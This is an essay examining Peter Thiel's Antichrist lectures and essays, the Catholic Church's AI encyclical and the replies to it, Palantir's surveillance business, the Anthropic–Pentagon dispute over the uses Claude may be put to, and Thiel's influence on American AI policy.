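Leo published his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on 25 May. The Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) describes its subject as the safeguarding of "the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo presented it himself, though popes usually leave this to cardinals. According to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas*, the guests included Christopher Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who had once received money from the Thiel Fellowship. Olah's presence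 gives Thiel some reason to see the Vatican and the more cautious AI companies as each other's allies.

Leo signed the letter on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the Industrial Revolution. Leo XIII defended private property against the socialists and did not ask anyone to give up factories, but he asked governments to protect workers and upheld their right to organise.

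Pope Leo has made similar requests about AI. Tuddenham reports that he has urged AI companies to build strong ethical guardrails into their models and warned that growing reliance on AI could change what it means to be human. In December 2025 he asked people to "pause and reflect" on how AI might affect children. MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, would find the guardrails he urged far too weak. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, recommended the encyclical as a book about how AI can raise human dignity as well as damage it. R. R. Reno, the editor of First Things, called it "a measured assessment" in the same 2026 issue of the magazine that carried Thiel's essay on the Antichrist.

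The Vatican wants international rules on AI. Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty in December 2023. Faggioli (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* that in July 2026 the Vatican hosted more than 200 researchers and public figures at a meeting inspired by the encyclical, and that a group of Nobel laureates signed a declaration in Rome on peace in the age of AI and nuclear weapons. This internationalism is the part of the Church's position that most directly offends Thiel.

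### "Working for the Chinese Communists"

Thiel attacked the encyclical on 30 June in Aspen, on the same panel at which he accused Anthropic of planning to rig an election. According to the National Catholic Reporter, which relied on CNN's account, he argued that American policymakers might listen to the pope but Chinese leaders probably would not. The letter would therefore slow only the American side of the AI race, and Leo was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists". The audience laughed. Walters makes clear that Thiel thought the pope was helping them inadvertently.

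The Catholic scholars who replied to Thiel focused mostly on his attitude. Massimo Faggioli, a church historian, heard a wartime mentality in which anyone not working with us must be working for the enemy. David Gibson of Fordham University thought Thiel resented anyone who would limit what he wants, and Daniel Rober of Sacred Heart University thought the remarks were "designed more to provoke than engage".

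The reasoning still deserves an answer, because a moral appeal restrains only those who heed it. American politicians need Catholic votes, since about one in five American adults is Catholic, but the Chinese Communist Party does not need votes to stay in power. If Congress adopted strict limits on AI and China adopted none, China would gain ground on the United States.

But Thiel has to assume that the pope's requests would slow American companies substantially, and guardrails would not necessarily do that. He also has to assume that China would race ahead without restraint. Yet he had told Joe Rogan that the Chinese Communist Party might not accept the risk AI posed to its own control, and China has required security reviews of many public chatbots since 2023. On 17 July, less than three weeks after the Aspen panel, Xi Jinping called for global governance of AI in a speech in Shanghai. Faggioli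 notes that Catholic observers disagree about whether the Chinese are sincere. Xi may want rules that constrain the Americans, and his speech was not binding, but the Chinese government was at least asking for the global governance that Thiel said it would ignore.

Thiel says that China will win if America restrains AI alone. An agreement that bound both countries would meet this objection, but he regards such agreements as steps towards a one-world government and fears they would bring the Antichrist. Together, these objections rule out any serious limit on AI, however dangerous it becomes. Thiel could avoid this by arguing instead that nobody could verify Chinese compliance, which would be a reasonable argument about inspections and would not depend on the Antichrist.

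Faggioli compares Leo's letter with *Pacem in Terris*, which John XXIII published in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis. John stopped the Church from acting as chaplain to the West in its struggle with communism, which dismayed many Western politicians and theologians. He also called for a worldwide public authority, because he thought separate states could no longer secure the common good of all. The papal position that Thiel disputes is therefore much older than Leo's papacy or modern AI.

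### "The Pope and the Antichrist"

Two weeks after Aspen, Thiel and Sam Wolfe published a second essay in First Things, *The Pope and the Antichrist*. It is mainly about Benedict XVI, the German theologian Joseph Ratzinger, who resigned as pope in 2013. The essay does not mention Leo, and AI comes up once, in a list of dangers that young people fear. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents the essay as a portrait of the people who regulate technology and the climate, but Thiel and Wolfe do not discuss regulators.

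They start from the story by Vladimir Solovyov that Thiel had discussed in his interviews. Solovyov's Antichrist is a humanitarian who becomes famous with a book called *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity*, which has something to please everyone. "Christ brought the sword," he says, and promises to bring peace. After becoming emperor and ending war and hunger, he summons the churches to a council and offers each what it has most wanted: a restored papacy for the Catholics, a centre of learning for the Orthodox and an institute for biblical research for the Protestants. Most delegates accept. Then the Orthodox elder John asks him to declare his faith in Christ, and he cannot.

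Solovyov warns that Christians might trade their faith for a ruler's good works, and a sympathetic reader could find that relevant to a Church that spends much of its time on world peace and the environment. But in the story the pope, Peter II, refuses the emperor's offer and formally condemns him. The emperor also wins people over by feeding them, and the fear of annihilation is Thiel's addition.

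Thiel and Wolfe argue that Benedict believed he was living in the end times and spent most of his life only hinting at it. As a young scholar he wrote a thesis on Bonaventure, a thirteenth-century theologian who held that Christians should watch for the end of the world even though they could not know its date. In 1988 he opened a lecture in New York with Solovyov's story of the Antichrist. As pope, he had a cardinal preach to the Vatican's leaders about the same story in 2007, and praised the preaching as a precise diagnosis of the times. He spoke more plainly after resigning. In 2015 he wrote to a Slovak politician that the power of the Antichrist was expanding, and in 2018 he told his biographer that modern society had an "anti-Christian creed" and punished those who opposed it.

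These passages show that Benedict took the Antichrist more seriously than most people remember. Thiel and Wolfe then claim that he suspected Hans Küng, his former colleague at the University of Tübingen, whom John Paul II had banned from teaching Catholic theology. Küng spent his later career promoting a "global ethic", a set of moral principles that all religions could share, and argued that nations could not have peace unless religions did. Robert Spaemann, a philosopher and friend of Benedict, attacked the project in 1996 as a soft Christianity that discourages thought about the Last Judgment. Thiel and Wolfe compare Spaemann's description with Solovyov's account of the emperor's book, which is strikingly similar.

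A resemblance that Spaemann noticed is poor evidence of Benedict's views. The main clue is that Solovyov gives his Antichrist an honorary doctorate from Tübingen, a detail Benedict mentioned twice. But Solovyov wrote in 1900, when Tübingen was famous for sceptical biblical scholarship and Küng had not yet been born. In 1988 Benedict used the detail to introduce a criticism of the biblical scholars Martin Dibelius and Rudolf Bultmann. Thiel and Wolfe also don't mention that Benedict invited Küng to Castel Gandolfo in September 2005, a few months after his election, for a long and friendly conversation, after which the Vatican announced that he appreciated Küng's work on shared moral values.

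They also leave out *Caritas in Veritate*, Benedict's 2009 encyclical, which described an urgent need for "a true world political authority". He wanted it to manage the world economy, bring about disarmament and protect the environment, but he insisted that it be limited by law and leave to smaller bodies whatever they could do themselves. This is much closer to a one-world government than anything Leo is reported to have asked for on AI. Benedict feared the Antichrist, so he evidently did not think a world authority would lead to one.

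The essay also asks whether Benedict suspected his successor, Pope Francis, of being the Antichrist. Thiel and Wolfe recall an old prophecy that the Antichrist would become pope after a virtuous one, and call the theory tempting before setting it aside in favour of Küng. The National Catholic Reporter describes this as an insinuation that Francis was an Antichrist figure. The essay rejects the idea as an account of Benedict's opinion, but Thiel and Wolfe never say that it is false, even though they criticise Benedict for hinting when he should have spoken openly.

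Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) criticizes the essay on political grounds. It argues that Thiel misunderstands Ratzinger and wants a Catholicism that fits into the Trump administration's system, and that a pope serving an American president would harm both the Church and the United States. This may attribute too definite a plan to Thiel, who is a Protestant and wrote mostly about a dead pope. But it does explain why he might prefer Benedict to Leo, who can respond to him.

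### The entrepreneur as restrainer

Douglas Farrow, a conservative Catholic theologian, wrote his reply for the journal's readers. He thinks Thiel and Wolfe implicitly cast the technology entrepreneur as the katechon. On Farrow's reading of their two essays, a would-be world ruler must take control of technology to control people, so an entrepreneur who keeps it developing too fast for that holds back the Antichrist. Farrow admits that he filled in some of the argument himself.

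Farrow first objects that "Antichrist or Armageddon?" is not a biblical question. Thiel answers "neither", but in the New Testament the two belong together, and Farrow writes that Armageddon is "Antichrist's doing and Antichrist's fate". Christians cannot avoid one by accepting the other, or avoid both through invention. This is a serious problem for Thiel as an orthodox Christian, but it matters less to his secular argument, since a person can fear both tyranny and nuclear war without believing that scripture links them.

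Farrow's second objection is that Thiel wants to restrain the wrong thing. Farrow takes Paul's "mystery of lawlessness" to include the lust for power, which may be as strong in an entrepreneur as in an official. Farrow suspects that Thiel would help America restrain China even at the risk of making America more like China, with companies and the state sharing ever more data about citizens. Thiel himself feared this in 2018, when he called AI communist.

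Farrow agrees with Thiel that Christians should not fear experiment and invention, but he calls for prudence and asks whose prudence it should be. He also asks why Thiel and Wolfe "show no interest in Jesus Christ". Spadaro, who is much closer to Francis's side of the Church, likewise finds Christ missing as a living presence. Ordinary partisanship is unlikely to explain a complaint shared by critics so far apart in Catholic politics.

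Palaver, who introduced Thiel to this side of Carl Schmitt's thought, has urged people to "desacralize the katechon", which would mean treating forces of order as useful but fallible, with no sacred mission. Thiel's friends are less troubled by his theology. Lonsdale, who says Thiel gave some of his private lectures at the University of Austin, calls him one of the leading thinkers of the age. Spadaro comes closer to a theological defence, crediting Thiel with taking the Bible's apocalyptic books seriously and refusing to turn Christianity into a code of good citizenship.

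### Nashville

Thiel gave his last series of the year at the Grand Lodge of Tennessee, a Masonic hall in downtown Nashville, on four Mondays from 28 September to 19 October. A local publication, The Pamphleteer, and a school called Meriwether Academy publicly backed it. *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (2026), by Jill Smiley, who attended for Baptist News Global, describes guards collecting pens, notebooks, make-up and Bibles at the door. Despite these precautions, the Nashville Scene had several full transcripts and recordings within an hour of the first lecture, according to *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures* (Motycka, 2026).

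Politico's recordings of the first two lectures, which Tuddenham quotes, include Thiel's attack on Obama and the pope and his "brainwashed" remark. Thiel said both men knew AI was unpopular and wanted to use this "to boost their own popularity". He thought the Democrats had no ideas but could "at least oppose AI".

At a September fundraiser, Obama told House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries that Democrats should prepare a framework for a public conversation about AI policy if they won the chamber. He also wanted the party's presidential hopefuls to make AI a central issue, but he had not asked the party to oppose AI. Thiel may well be right that Obama was thinking about votes, but the popularity of a cause is not evidence that it is mistaken.

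Thiel was harsher about Leo. "He needed something politically popular to distract from the church's child sex abuse scandals," Thiel said, "and he found it in AI." The scandals are real, and the Church has often handled them very badly. But Francis had already spoken about AI for years, and two days after his election Leo named it as a reason for choosing his papal name. In the remarks Politico published, Thiel gave no evidence that Leo took up AI as a distraction.

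The charge also fits badly with Thiel's theory, in which the Antichrist gains power by frightening people with the end of the world and offering to save them in exchange for obedience. Leo has mostly spoken about children, human dignity and the common good rather than human extinction.

*Peter Thiel Warns That a Future Democratic President* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that in the leaked recordings Thiel imagined a future Democratic president as the Antichrist, using rules on technology to impose a world government. He warned that the Vatican would not resist such a person, and reportedly urged his listeners to make Nashville the "Global Capital of Protestantism" instead. The newsletter is a much weaker source than Politico. If it is accurate, Thiel had lost confidence in the Vatican within months of writing that he hoped to be "more Catholic than the average Catholic".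 An American president would also be unlikely to become a world tyrant, since presidents must leave office after two terms and cannot pass laws without Congress.

Reporters who followed the series to its end disagreed about how much Thiel had committed himself to. In *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026), Jay PH thought the last two lectures made Thiel's speculations more concrete and systematic, but left with the impression that he was hedging his bets. In *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, Motycka complained that after about six hours of political, economic and religious history, Thiel had still not delivered the Antichrist.

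Smiley proposed Thiel as a candidate, arguing that he had unintentionally described himself, since he has extreme wealth, political influence and technology that helps the state watch its citizens. Her identification has the same flaw as his, because a description loose enough to fit a pope, a former president and a student of Greek prophecy will fit a great many people. But Thiel does chair the company that sells the surveillance technology she mentions.

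## Palantir and the charge of self-interest

Smiley's joke reflects a serious objection: Thiel fears a state that watches everyone, yet he co-founded a company that helps states watch people. Critics also complain that he uses theology to condemn the people who might regulate his businesses. These two charges are hard to reconcile, because Palantir's best customers are strong governments with large databases, and Thiel's theological warnings against such governments should hurt its sales.

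### What Palantir sells

A large government agency keeps records in many systems that nobody designed to work together. Visa applications may be in one, vehicle registrations in another and police reports in a third. Palantir's engineers connect these systems and match their contents to a common model of people, addresses, vehicles and events. An official can then search for a name, see everything linked to it, and often open a case or assign a team from the same screen. The company sells one product, Gotham, mainly to armies, police forces and intelligence services, and another, Foundry, to civilian agencies and businesses. A third product, AIP, lets language models work with the same data.

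In an older statement answering human rights campaigners, Palantir said it does not provide "surveillance or collection tools" and that its customers already have access to the data. This is mostly accurate but leaves out why joining records matters. A tax office with someone's income and a clinic with their address can each do limited harm. An official who can see both records, along with details of the person's car and relatives, can find and pressure that person. The US Supreme Court recognised this in 1989, when it held that a compiled criminal record could be private even if each entry was public somewhere.

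### Thiel's stake in the company

Alex Karp has been Palantir's chief executive since 2005, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Palantir Technologies Inc (PLTR) 2026 Annual Meeting*, while Thiel chairs the board. A chairman does not usually choose customers, but Palantir's founders have unusual voting power. Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares that a trust holds for Thiel, Karp and a third founder, Stephen Cohen. These shares carry more votes as the founders' other holdings shrink, which keeps their combined votes just under 50%. The trustee follows the majority of the three, so Karp and Cohen can outvote Thiel.

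Thiel's affiliates also held 58.1 million shares outside the founders' agreement in April 2026. At the 30 November price, they were worth about $9.8 billion, roughly a quarter of his estimated fortune. His full stake may be larger, because that figure omits any shares he has placed under the agreement.

Thiel has both sold and bought Palantir shares. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he had a plan to sell up to two million shares, and he sold that number in March for $289.7 million, according to Paydirt's *Peter Thiel bought $122.3M of Palantir Technologies (PLTR)*. On 20 November he bought 850,100 at nearly the same price per share. *Corporate Insiders Are Buying Stocks at the Fastest Pace Since May 2025* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that he had set up the purchase in August, so it was not a response to November's fall in share prices. Both trades were small compared with the stake he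 kept.

### Finding people to deport

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports immigrants, has used Palantir's software since 2014. Palantir used to defend this work by saying that it dealt only with Homeland Security Investigations, the part of ICE that pursues crimes such as trafficking. A different branch carries out deportations.

That defence no longer works. In spring 2025, ICE awarded Palantir tens of millions of dollars to improve its systems for choosing and finding people to deport. In *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database*, 404 Media published an internal page in which the company explained the project to its staff. In January 2026, 404 Media drew on a user guide to describe a tool called ELITE, which shows agents a map of possible targets, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address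 is to be current.

ICE is enforcing laws that Congress passed, and a government that deports people needs to know where they live. Better records might even prevent some mistaken arrests. But Palantir had distinguished between two branches of the agency when describing its work, and under a new president that work expanded from one branch to the other. A company's description of its current work therefore guarantees little about what it will do later.

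The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows* links Palantir to a wider effort by the Trump administration to combine data across federal agencies. In May 2025, The New York Times reported on the company's part in that effort. According to Israel Hayom (2025), another report, by MSNBC, raised concerns about Palantir's talks with the Social Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Palantir called the Times article "blatantly untrue" and said it never collects data to spy unlawfully on Americans. If Palantir does help the IRS combine its records, Thiel, as the company's chairman, will be profiting from the kind of financial surveillance he compared in San Francisco to the mark of the beast.

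### Maven and the quarrel over Claude

Maven began in 2017 as the Pentagon project that Google later abandoned, to Thiel's annoyance. Palantir became its main contractor. The system now puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on a single map. Image-recognition software marks objects that may be targets, officers check them, and the system helps match each target with an aircraft or gun that could hit it. In 2024 Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported that about 20 people in an American army unit using Maven could do the targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

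Probasco's finding is good news for an army short of staff, but it should worry anyone who fears tyranny. Repressive governments have always needed the cooperation of many officials, some of whom refuse, leak or work slowly. Software that lets 20 people do the work of 2,000 removes most of those chances to resist, whoever is in charge.

Since November 2024 Palantir has offered American defence and intelligence agencies Anthropic's Claude inside its own software. Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, insisted that the military be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to drop the exclusions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk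 to the military's supply chain, a label meant for firms that a foreign enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, and Maven reportedly still ran Claude. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026 that the system had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had released no findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he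 did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

Hegseth had a reasonable argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights. Anthropic could reply that a supplier may choose what it sells, and that American law has not caught up with what AI can do with data the government can lawfully buy. Thiel accuses Anthropic of planning to rig an election, and it was founded by people close to the movement he calls brainwashed. The dispute is awkward for him because the company was trying to keep a government from using AI to watch its own citizens, the use he feared when he called AI communist in 2018.

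### Douthat's question

The Nerd Reich reproduces a June 2025 exchange in which Ross Douthat put the problem to Thiel. Douthat imagined an Antichrist who would stop all technological progress but say, "I really like what Palantir has done so far." He asked whether it would be an irony of history if the man who worried publicly about the Antichrist accidentally hastened his arrival.

"Look, there are all these different scenarios," Thiel said, and added that he obviously did not think he was doing that. Douthat said he did not think so either, and went back to asking how the world might come to accept permanent authoritarian rule.

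Douthat had asked about an accident, but Thiel answered by describing his intentions. Thiel also holds other people to a stricter standard, since he thinks Yudkowsky and Thunberg can serve the Antichrist without knowing it. By that standard, his own good intentions do not clear him. Working software that can find anyone in a country would be more immediately useful to a tyrant than an essay about superintelligence.

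Thiel could have said that other companies would build tools like Palantir's anyway, perhaps with fewer safeguards, or that free countries need them against terrorists and hostile states. These are respectable arguments, but they require weighing a present danger against the chance that someone will misuse the remedy. Safety advocates ask for the same weighing when they propose inspecting data centres.

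### Echelon and the United Nations

Thiel had given a fuller answer two decades earlier. In July 2004, about a year after Palantir's founding, he presented an essay called *The Straussian Moment* at a small conference with Girard at Stanford, and it appeared in a book in 2007. Thiel argues in the essay that the attacks of 11 September 2001 exposed a weakness in modern Western politics. Since the Enlightenment, he says, the West has kept the peace by avoiding questions about religion and human nature, so it could not understand enemies who were willing to die for their answers.

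Thiel's opening resembles Bostrom's later paper. He wrote that technology had advanced so far that "a tiny number of people" could cause unprecedented death and damage. He concluded that the West needed more security and less freedom, including more identification cards and "invasions of privacy". He dismissed the American Civil Liberties Union's defence of inviolable rights as an anachronism. Bostrom applied much the same reasoning to technologies that did not yet exist, and Thiel now treats Bostrom's conclusion as a path to tyranny.

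The essay then considers three thinkers. The first, Carl Schmitt, would have the West recognise its enemy and fight. Thiel objects that victory would make the West resemble what it fought: "one must choose one's enemies well, for one will soon be just like them." The second, Leo Strauss, was a German-American philosopher who believed that great writers hide dangerous truths between the lines, and that even a just society needs spies. Here, in his most quoted proposal, Thiel contrasts the endless debates of the United Nations with Echelon, which he describes as the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services, and calls Echelon "the decisive path to a truly global pax Americana".

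Echelon was narrower than that. It was a system that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand ran to intercept communications. But Thiel's preference is clear. In an e-flux essay, Giorgio Cesarale and Matteo Pasquinelli read the passage as an advertisement for the kind of company Thiel had just helped to start. Thiel's essay never mentions Palantir, and it moves on from Strauss to Girard, who in Thiel's view saw something Strauss had missed, that violence kept secret will eventually come to light. Thiel closes by advising a Christian statesman "in every close case, to side with peace", and by warning that every injustice will one day be exposed. This is an odd ending for a manifesto in favour of secret services, but he never takes back what he wrote about Echelon.

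The passage suggests how Thiel might reconcile Palantir with his fear of a world state. He may think that surveillance by the United States and its allies protects the world from a single government, while the United Nations or a treaty on AI would lead towards one. This view has some merit, because he can consistently arm one side of a divided world if what he fears most is a state that has no rivals and that no one can escape.

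The phrase "truly global pax Americana" makes that reading harder to defend, because it describes a peace that one power enforces everywhere rather than a balance among rivals. Secret cooperation among the world's intelligence services would come closer to the inescapable web of global rules that Thiel describes than the United Nations does, since the United Nations debates in public, cannot tax anyone and has no army of its own. Citizens could not vote Echelon out, and for years most of them did not know it existed. MIRI's proposed treaty would be intrusive, but its terms would at least be published and each party could withdraw.

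Palantir's customers also make it harder to separate national power from power that extends beyond one country. They include the American, British and Israeli governments, and NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. Each customer controls its own data, so this is far from a single system. But governments could pool their records more easily if they already used the same software. A government can also oppress its own people without joining a world state. Thiel's distinction may help protect the world from a single ruler but offer little protection to an American whom the US government decides to surveil.

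### Access controls and audit logs

Palantir has a better defence than the one Thiel has given. In its whitepaper on privacy, Palantir says that data integration should go "hand in hand" with security, governance and privacy controls, and points to its long-standing team of engineers who work on civil liberties. The most important controls are access controls, which determine which officials may see a record and can limit this to a stated purpose, and audit logs, which record who searched for what. If a policeman looked up a former girlfriend, a well-kept log would show his name and the time of the search, whereas looking her up in a paper file might leave no trace.

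Palantir (2026) wrote to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, that it had built its software around the principles of European privacy law well before the law was final. It said it had also worked the laws of war into its defence products, though no government had required this. The Intercept (2025) quotes Karp making a stronger claim, that anyone who wanted to use the "deep state" to spy on people unlawfully would choose Palantir last. He repeated the argument on a podcast when David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, pressed him about civil liberties. The Intercept was unconvinced. In 2017 it had published documents from Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, that connected Palantir's software with XKEYSCORE, a system the National Security Agency used to search intercepted internet traffic.

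Karp's claim depends heavily on the word "unlawfully". Logs and permissions protect well against an official who breaks the rules but poorly against a government that writes them, because the customer decides who has access and who reads the logs. If a president orders agencies to share their data and the courts allow it, the software will share the data efficiently and record each access as authorized. Thiel fears a ruler who takes power legally, amid popular relief, and such a ruler could leave every access control in place.

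The dispute with EFF involves a similar point. Palantir denied building a "master" database for ICE, or a database of protesters, which some ICE agents had claimed to have. EFF answered that it had never alleged a single central database. It was concerned that agents can search many databases through one interface, so for them the separation may be "a distinction without a difference". EFF accepted one correction, that Palantir does not currently work with Customs and Border Protection, but noted that the company had left itself free to do so. EFF is right on the main question of what an agent can do. But separate databases can still matter to the people in them, because a court or a new government can cut one connection more easily than it can separate merged records.

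Outside checks on Palantir are weak. Boardroom Alpha lists shareholder proposals for the 2026 annual meeting, including requests for an assessment of the company's effect on human rights and an independent report on how it vets military uses of its products. The board, which Thiel chairs, recommended voting against them. Because the founders hold nearly half the votes, a proposal they jointly oppose can pass only if almost every other shareholder who votes supports it.

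### What Karp says about AI

Karp runs Palantir and does not share all of Thiel's opinions, though writers sometimes treat the company as an expression of Thiel's philosophy. Karp earned a doctorate in social theory in Frankfurt and supported Kamala Harris in 2024. He argues for military AI by pointing to rivalry with countries such as China and Russia, without Thiel's references to the Antichrist.

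In a July 2023 *New York Times* essay, "Our Oppenheimer Moment", Karp accepted that even the people who build large language models do not fully understand how they work, and he took seriously the possibility of such systems threatening their makers. He nevertheless wanted America to build AI weapons, because its adversaries would not stop to debate the matter. Thiel had said something similar to *Reason* in 2007. But Karp also called for technical and legal barriers to keep AI programs from connecting themselves to electrical grids, military networks and air traffic control, a form of regulation that a safety advocate could have proposed.

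Karp has harshly criticised technology companies that refuse military work. In March 2026, during the quarrel over Claude, he warned that an industry that took away white-collar jobs and also let down the military should expect the government to nationalise its technology. This political threat about jobs and defence differs from Thiel's accusation against the safety advocates, and Thiel's lectures are not evidence that Karp shares that accusation. Nor do Karp's assurances about privacy commit Thiel, who wrote in 2007 that the times required less privacy.

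### Would the theology exist without the money?

Lichtenberg makes the charge of self-interest most forcefully, writing that Thiel's Antichrist is "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio". He mentions the European Union's AI Act and people who want Palantir to explain its algorithms. He objects that the theology gives a divine mandate to political opinions Thiel already held. He does not conclude that Thiel is lying, since Thiel has studied these ideas for decades and draws on serious sources.

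The portrait matches Thiel's investments in AI companies better than it matches Palantir. Yudkowsky wants to stop the training of very large models, which Palantir buys rather than trains. A ban would deprive the company of better models but would not affect its databases. Campaign groups such as EFF threaten its contracts most directly, and Thiel is not reported to have called any of them legionnaires of the Antichrist. A law against combining the databases would not help Palantir, but other strict privacy laws could, because an agency that must log every search needs software that does it.

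The history of Thiel's ideas also counts against a purely financial explanation. Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*, a reprint of Laura Bullard's *Wired* article, traces the theories that became his "road map". He met them in the 1990s, before he had a fortune to protect. The 2004 essay already describes an Antichrist who wins the world by promising "peace and security". The European Commission did not propose its AI Act until 2021, so Thiel could hardly have invented the doctrine to defeat such laws.

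But the Antichrist of that essay differs from the one in the lectures. Thiel takes him from Schmitt, whose "sinister magician" subdues nature and gives people ease and comfort until they forget that they have souls. Thiel compares the result to *The Matrix*. This Antichrist is a master of technology, and a company promising abundance through AI would resemble him more than Yudkowsky does. By 2025 Thiel was saying that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite. His published explanation, that the atomic bomb turned people against science, does not account for the change, because the bomb was already almost sixty years old when he wrote the essay.

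The early essay is good evidence that Thiel sincerely believes in the danger of an Antichrist, but much weaker evidence that he would have identified that danger with AI safety if he had owned no AI companies. He already disliked technology bans when he was still funding Yudkowsky. He joined the two ideas later, after his investments had given him a reason to welcome the conclusion. People often sincerely believe convenient things, and Thiel himself may not know how much the money mattered.

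None of this shows that he is wrong about AI regulation, since an interested party can still make a sound argument. Readers can check his claims about productivity or treaties without knowing what he owns. His interests matter more when he claims to recognise the Antichrist's helpers, because readers can't check that and have to rely more on his judgement. He could strengthen his position by accepting a limit that goes against his own interests. An independent human rights assessment of Palantir would be a modest one, but the board he chairs asked shareholders to reject it.

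## Thiel's allies, money and American AI policy

Several people who once worked with Thiel have shaped American AI policy since 2025. JD Vance, a former employee, is vice president. Michael Kratsios, once chief of staff at Thiel's investment firm, directs the White House science office. David Sacks, a friend from Stanford, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. Before Trump returned to office, *How Peter Thiel's network of right-wing techies* (Mathews, 2024) described Thiel's associates as "infiltrating" the White House.

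All three men opposed rules that would slow AI down, as Thiel does. But so did many investors and executives who don't share his worry about the Antichrist, so the three men's agreement with Thiel is weak evidence that he influenced them.

### What Thiel has given to politicians

Thiel spoke for Trump at the Republican convention in July 2016 and pledged him $1.25 million that October. *Peter Thiel Pledges $1.25 Million to Support Donald Trump* (Morris, 2016) reported that Thiel would split the money between the campaign and a super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit if it does not coordinate with the candidate. He then gave much less for some years. According to Fortune (2018), his largest political gift since the 2016 election was $101,700 to the Republican National Committee in July 2018.

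He kept his distance from Trump's 2020 campaign but returned for the 2022 midterms. *The Banality of Peter Thiel's Evil* (Lehmann, 2026), a hostile column in The Nation, counts 16 candidates for Congress whom he backed that year. He gave $15 million to a super PAC supporting Vance's Senate run in Ohio and spent about as much on Blake Masters, his co-author on *Zero to One*, who lost in Arizona. These gifts probably had little to do with AI policy, because Vance won his seat three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

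Thiel then stayed out of the 2024 election. Mathews (2023) quotes him saying he would be "less involved" in *Why Peter Thiel won't fund any of the 2024 presidential candidates*. He resumed donating in February 2026, giving $1.5 million to Club for Growth Action, according to a federal filing cited in Bloomberg Government's *Billionaires Thiel and Uihlein Pump Millions Into Republican PAC* (2026). The group campaigns against high taxes and government regulation in general. For comparison, Elon Musk gave Republicans at least $276 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Three Megadonors Are Powering the GOP Spending Edge* (2026).

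Thiel may have given more than the filings record. In August 2026 Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio, said in his newsletter that a group "bankrolled" by Thiel was spending $3.6 million on television advertisements against him. Outsiders cannot easily check his claim, because such groups do not have to name their donors, and Brown had an obvious interest in running against an unpopular billionaire. He complained about surveillance and data centres, and did not accuse Thiel of opposing AI safety.

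### Vance in Paris

Vance worked at Mithril Capital, an investment firm Thiel co-founded. In his 2026 memoir *Communion*, he credits Thiel with a large part in the religious journey that led him to the Catholic Church. The National Catholic Reporter quotes Vance calling Thiel "possibly the smartest person I'd ever met".

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance said that he had come to talk about opportunity, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He criticised European rules and warned that large companies sometimes ask for safety regulation because it hurts their smaller competitors. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

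Thiel would probably have agreed with nearly all of this, but Vance gave ordinary economic reasons and did not say that people who fear AI are preparing a tyranny. Vance came closer to Thiel's thinking the next month, in a speech to technology investors in Washington. He argued that cheap foreign labour had become a crutch that let companies avoid innovating, which resembles Thiel's old contrast between globalisation and new technology. If Thiel's ideas influenced Vance's economics, they probably did so through the stagnation thesis rather than through Thiel's ideas about the Antichrist.

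In May 2025 Vice President Vance, a former employee of Thiel's, told Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. Asked whether the American government could pause AI if it became dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. He also said that the Church was better placed than the government to provide moral leadership on AI. Thiel has since attacked the pope for trying to provide it. According to The Guardian, Thiel told his San Francisco audience that he worried Vance was too close to the pope.

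### Kratsios at the United Nations

Kratsios went from Thiel Capital to the first Trump White House in 2017 and became the government's chief technology officer. He helped draft principles directing federal agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hold back AI. He returned in 2025 as director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. That July he, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented Trump's AI Action Plan, in which the administration promised to remove regulations and speed up data centre construction. The plan also called for research into how AI models work and government tests of whether the most advanced ones threaten national security, both of which many safety advocates had been asking for.

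On 24 September 2025, two days after Thiel's second San Francisco lecture, Kratsios spoke to the United Nations Security Council. He said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to establish central control of AI, and he dismissed "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as obstacles to progress. Thiel had also paired climate change and AI risk in his first lecture, when he named Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

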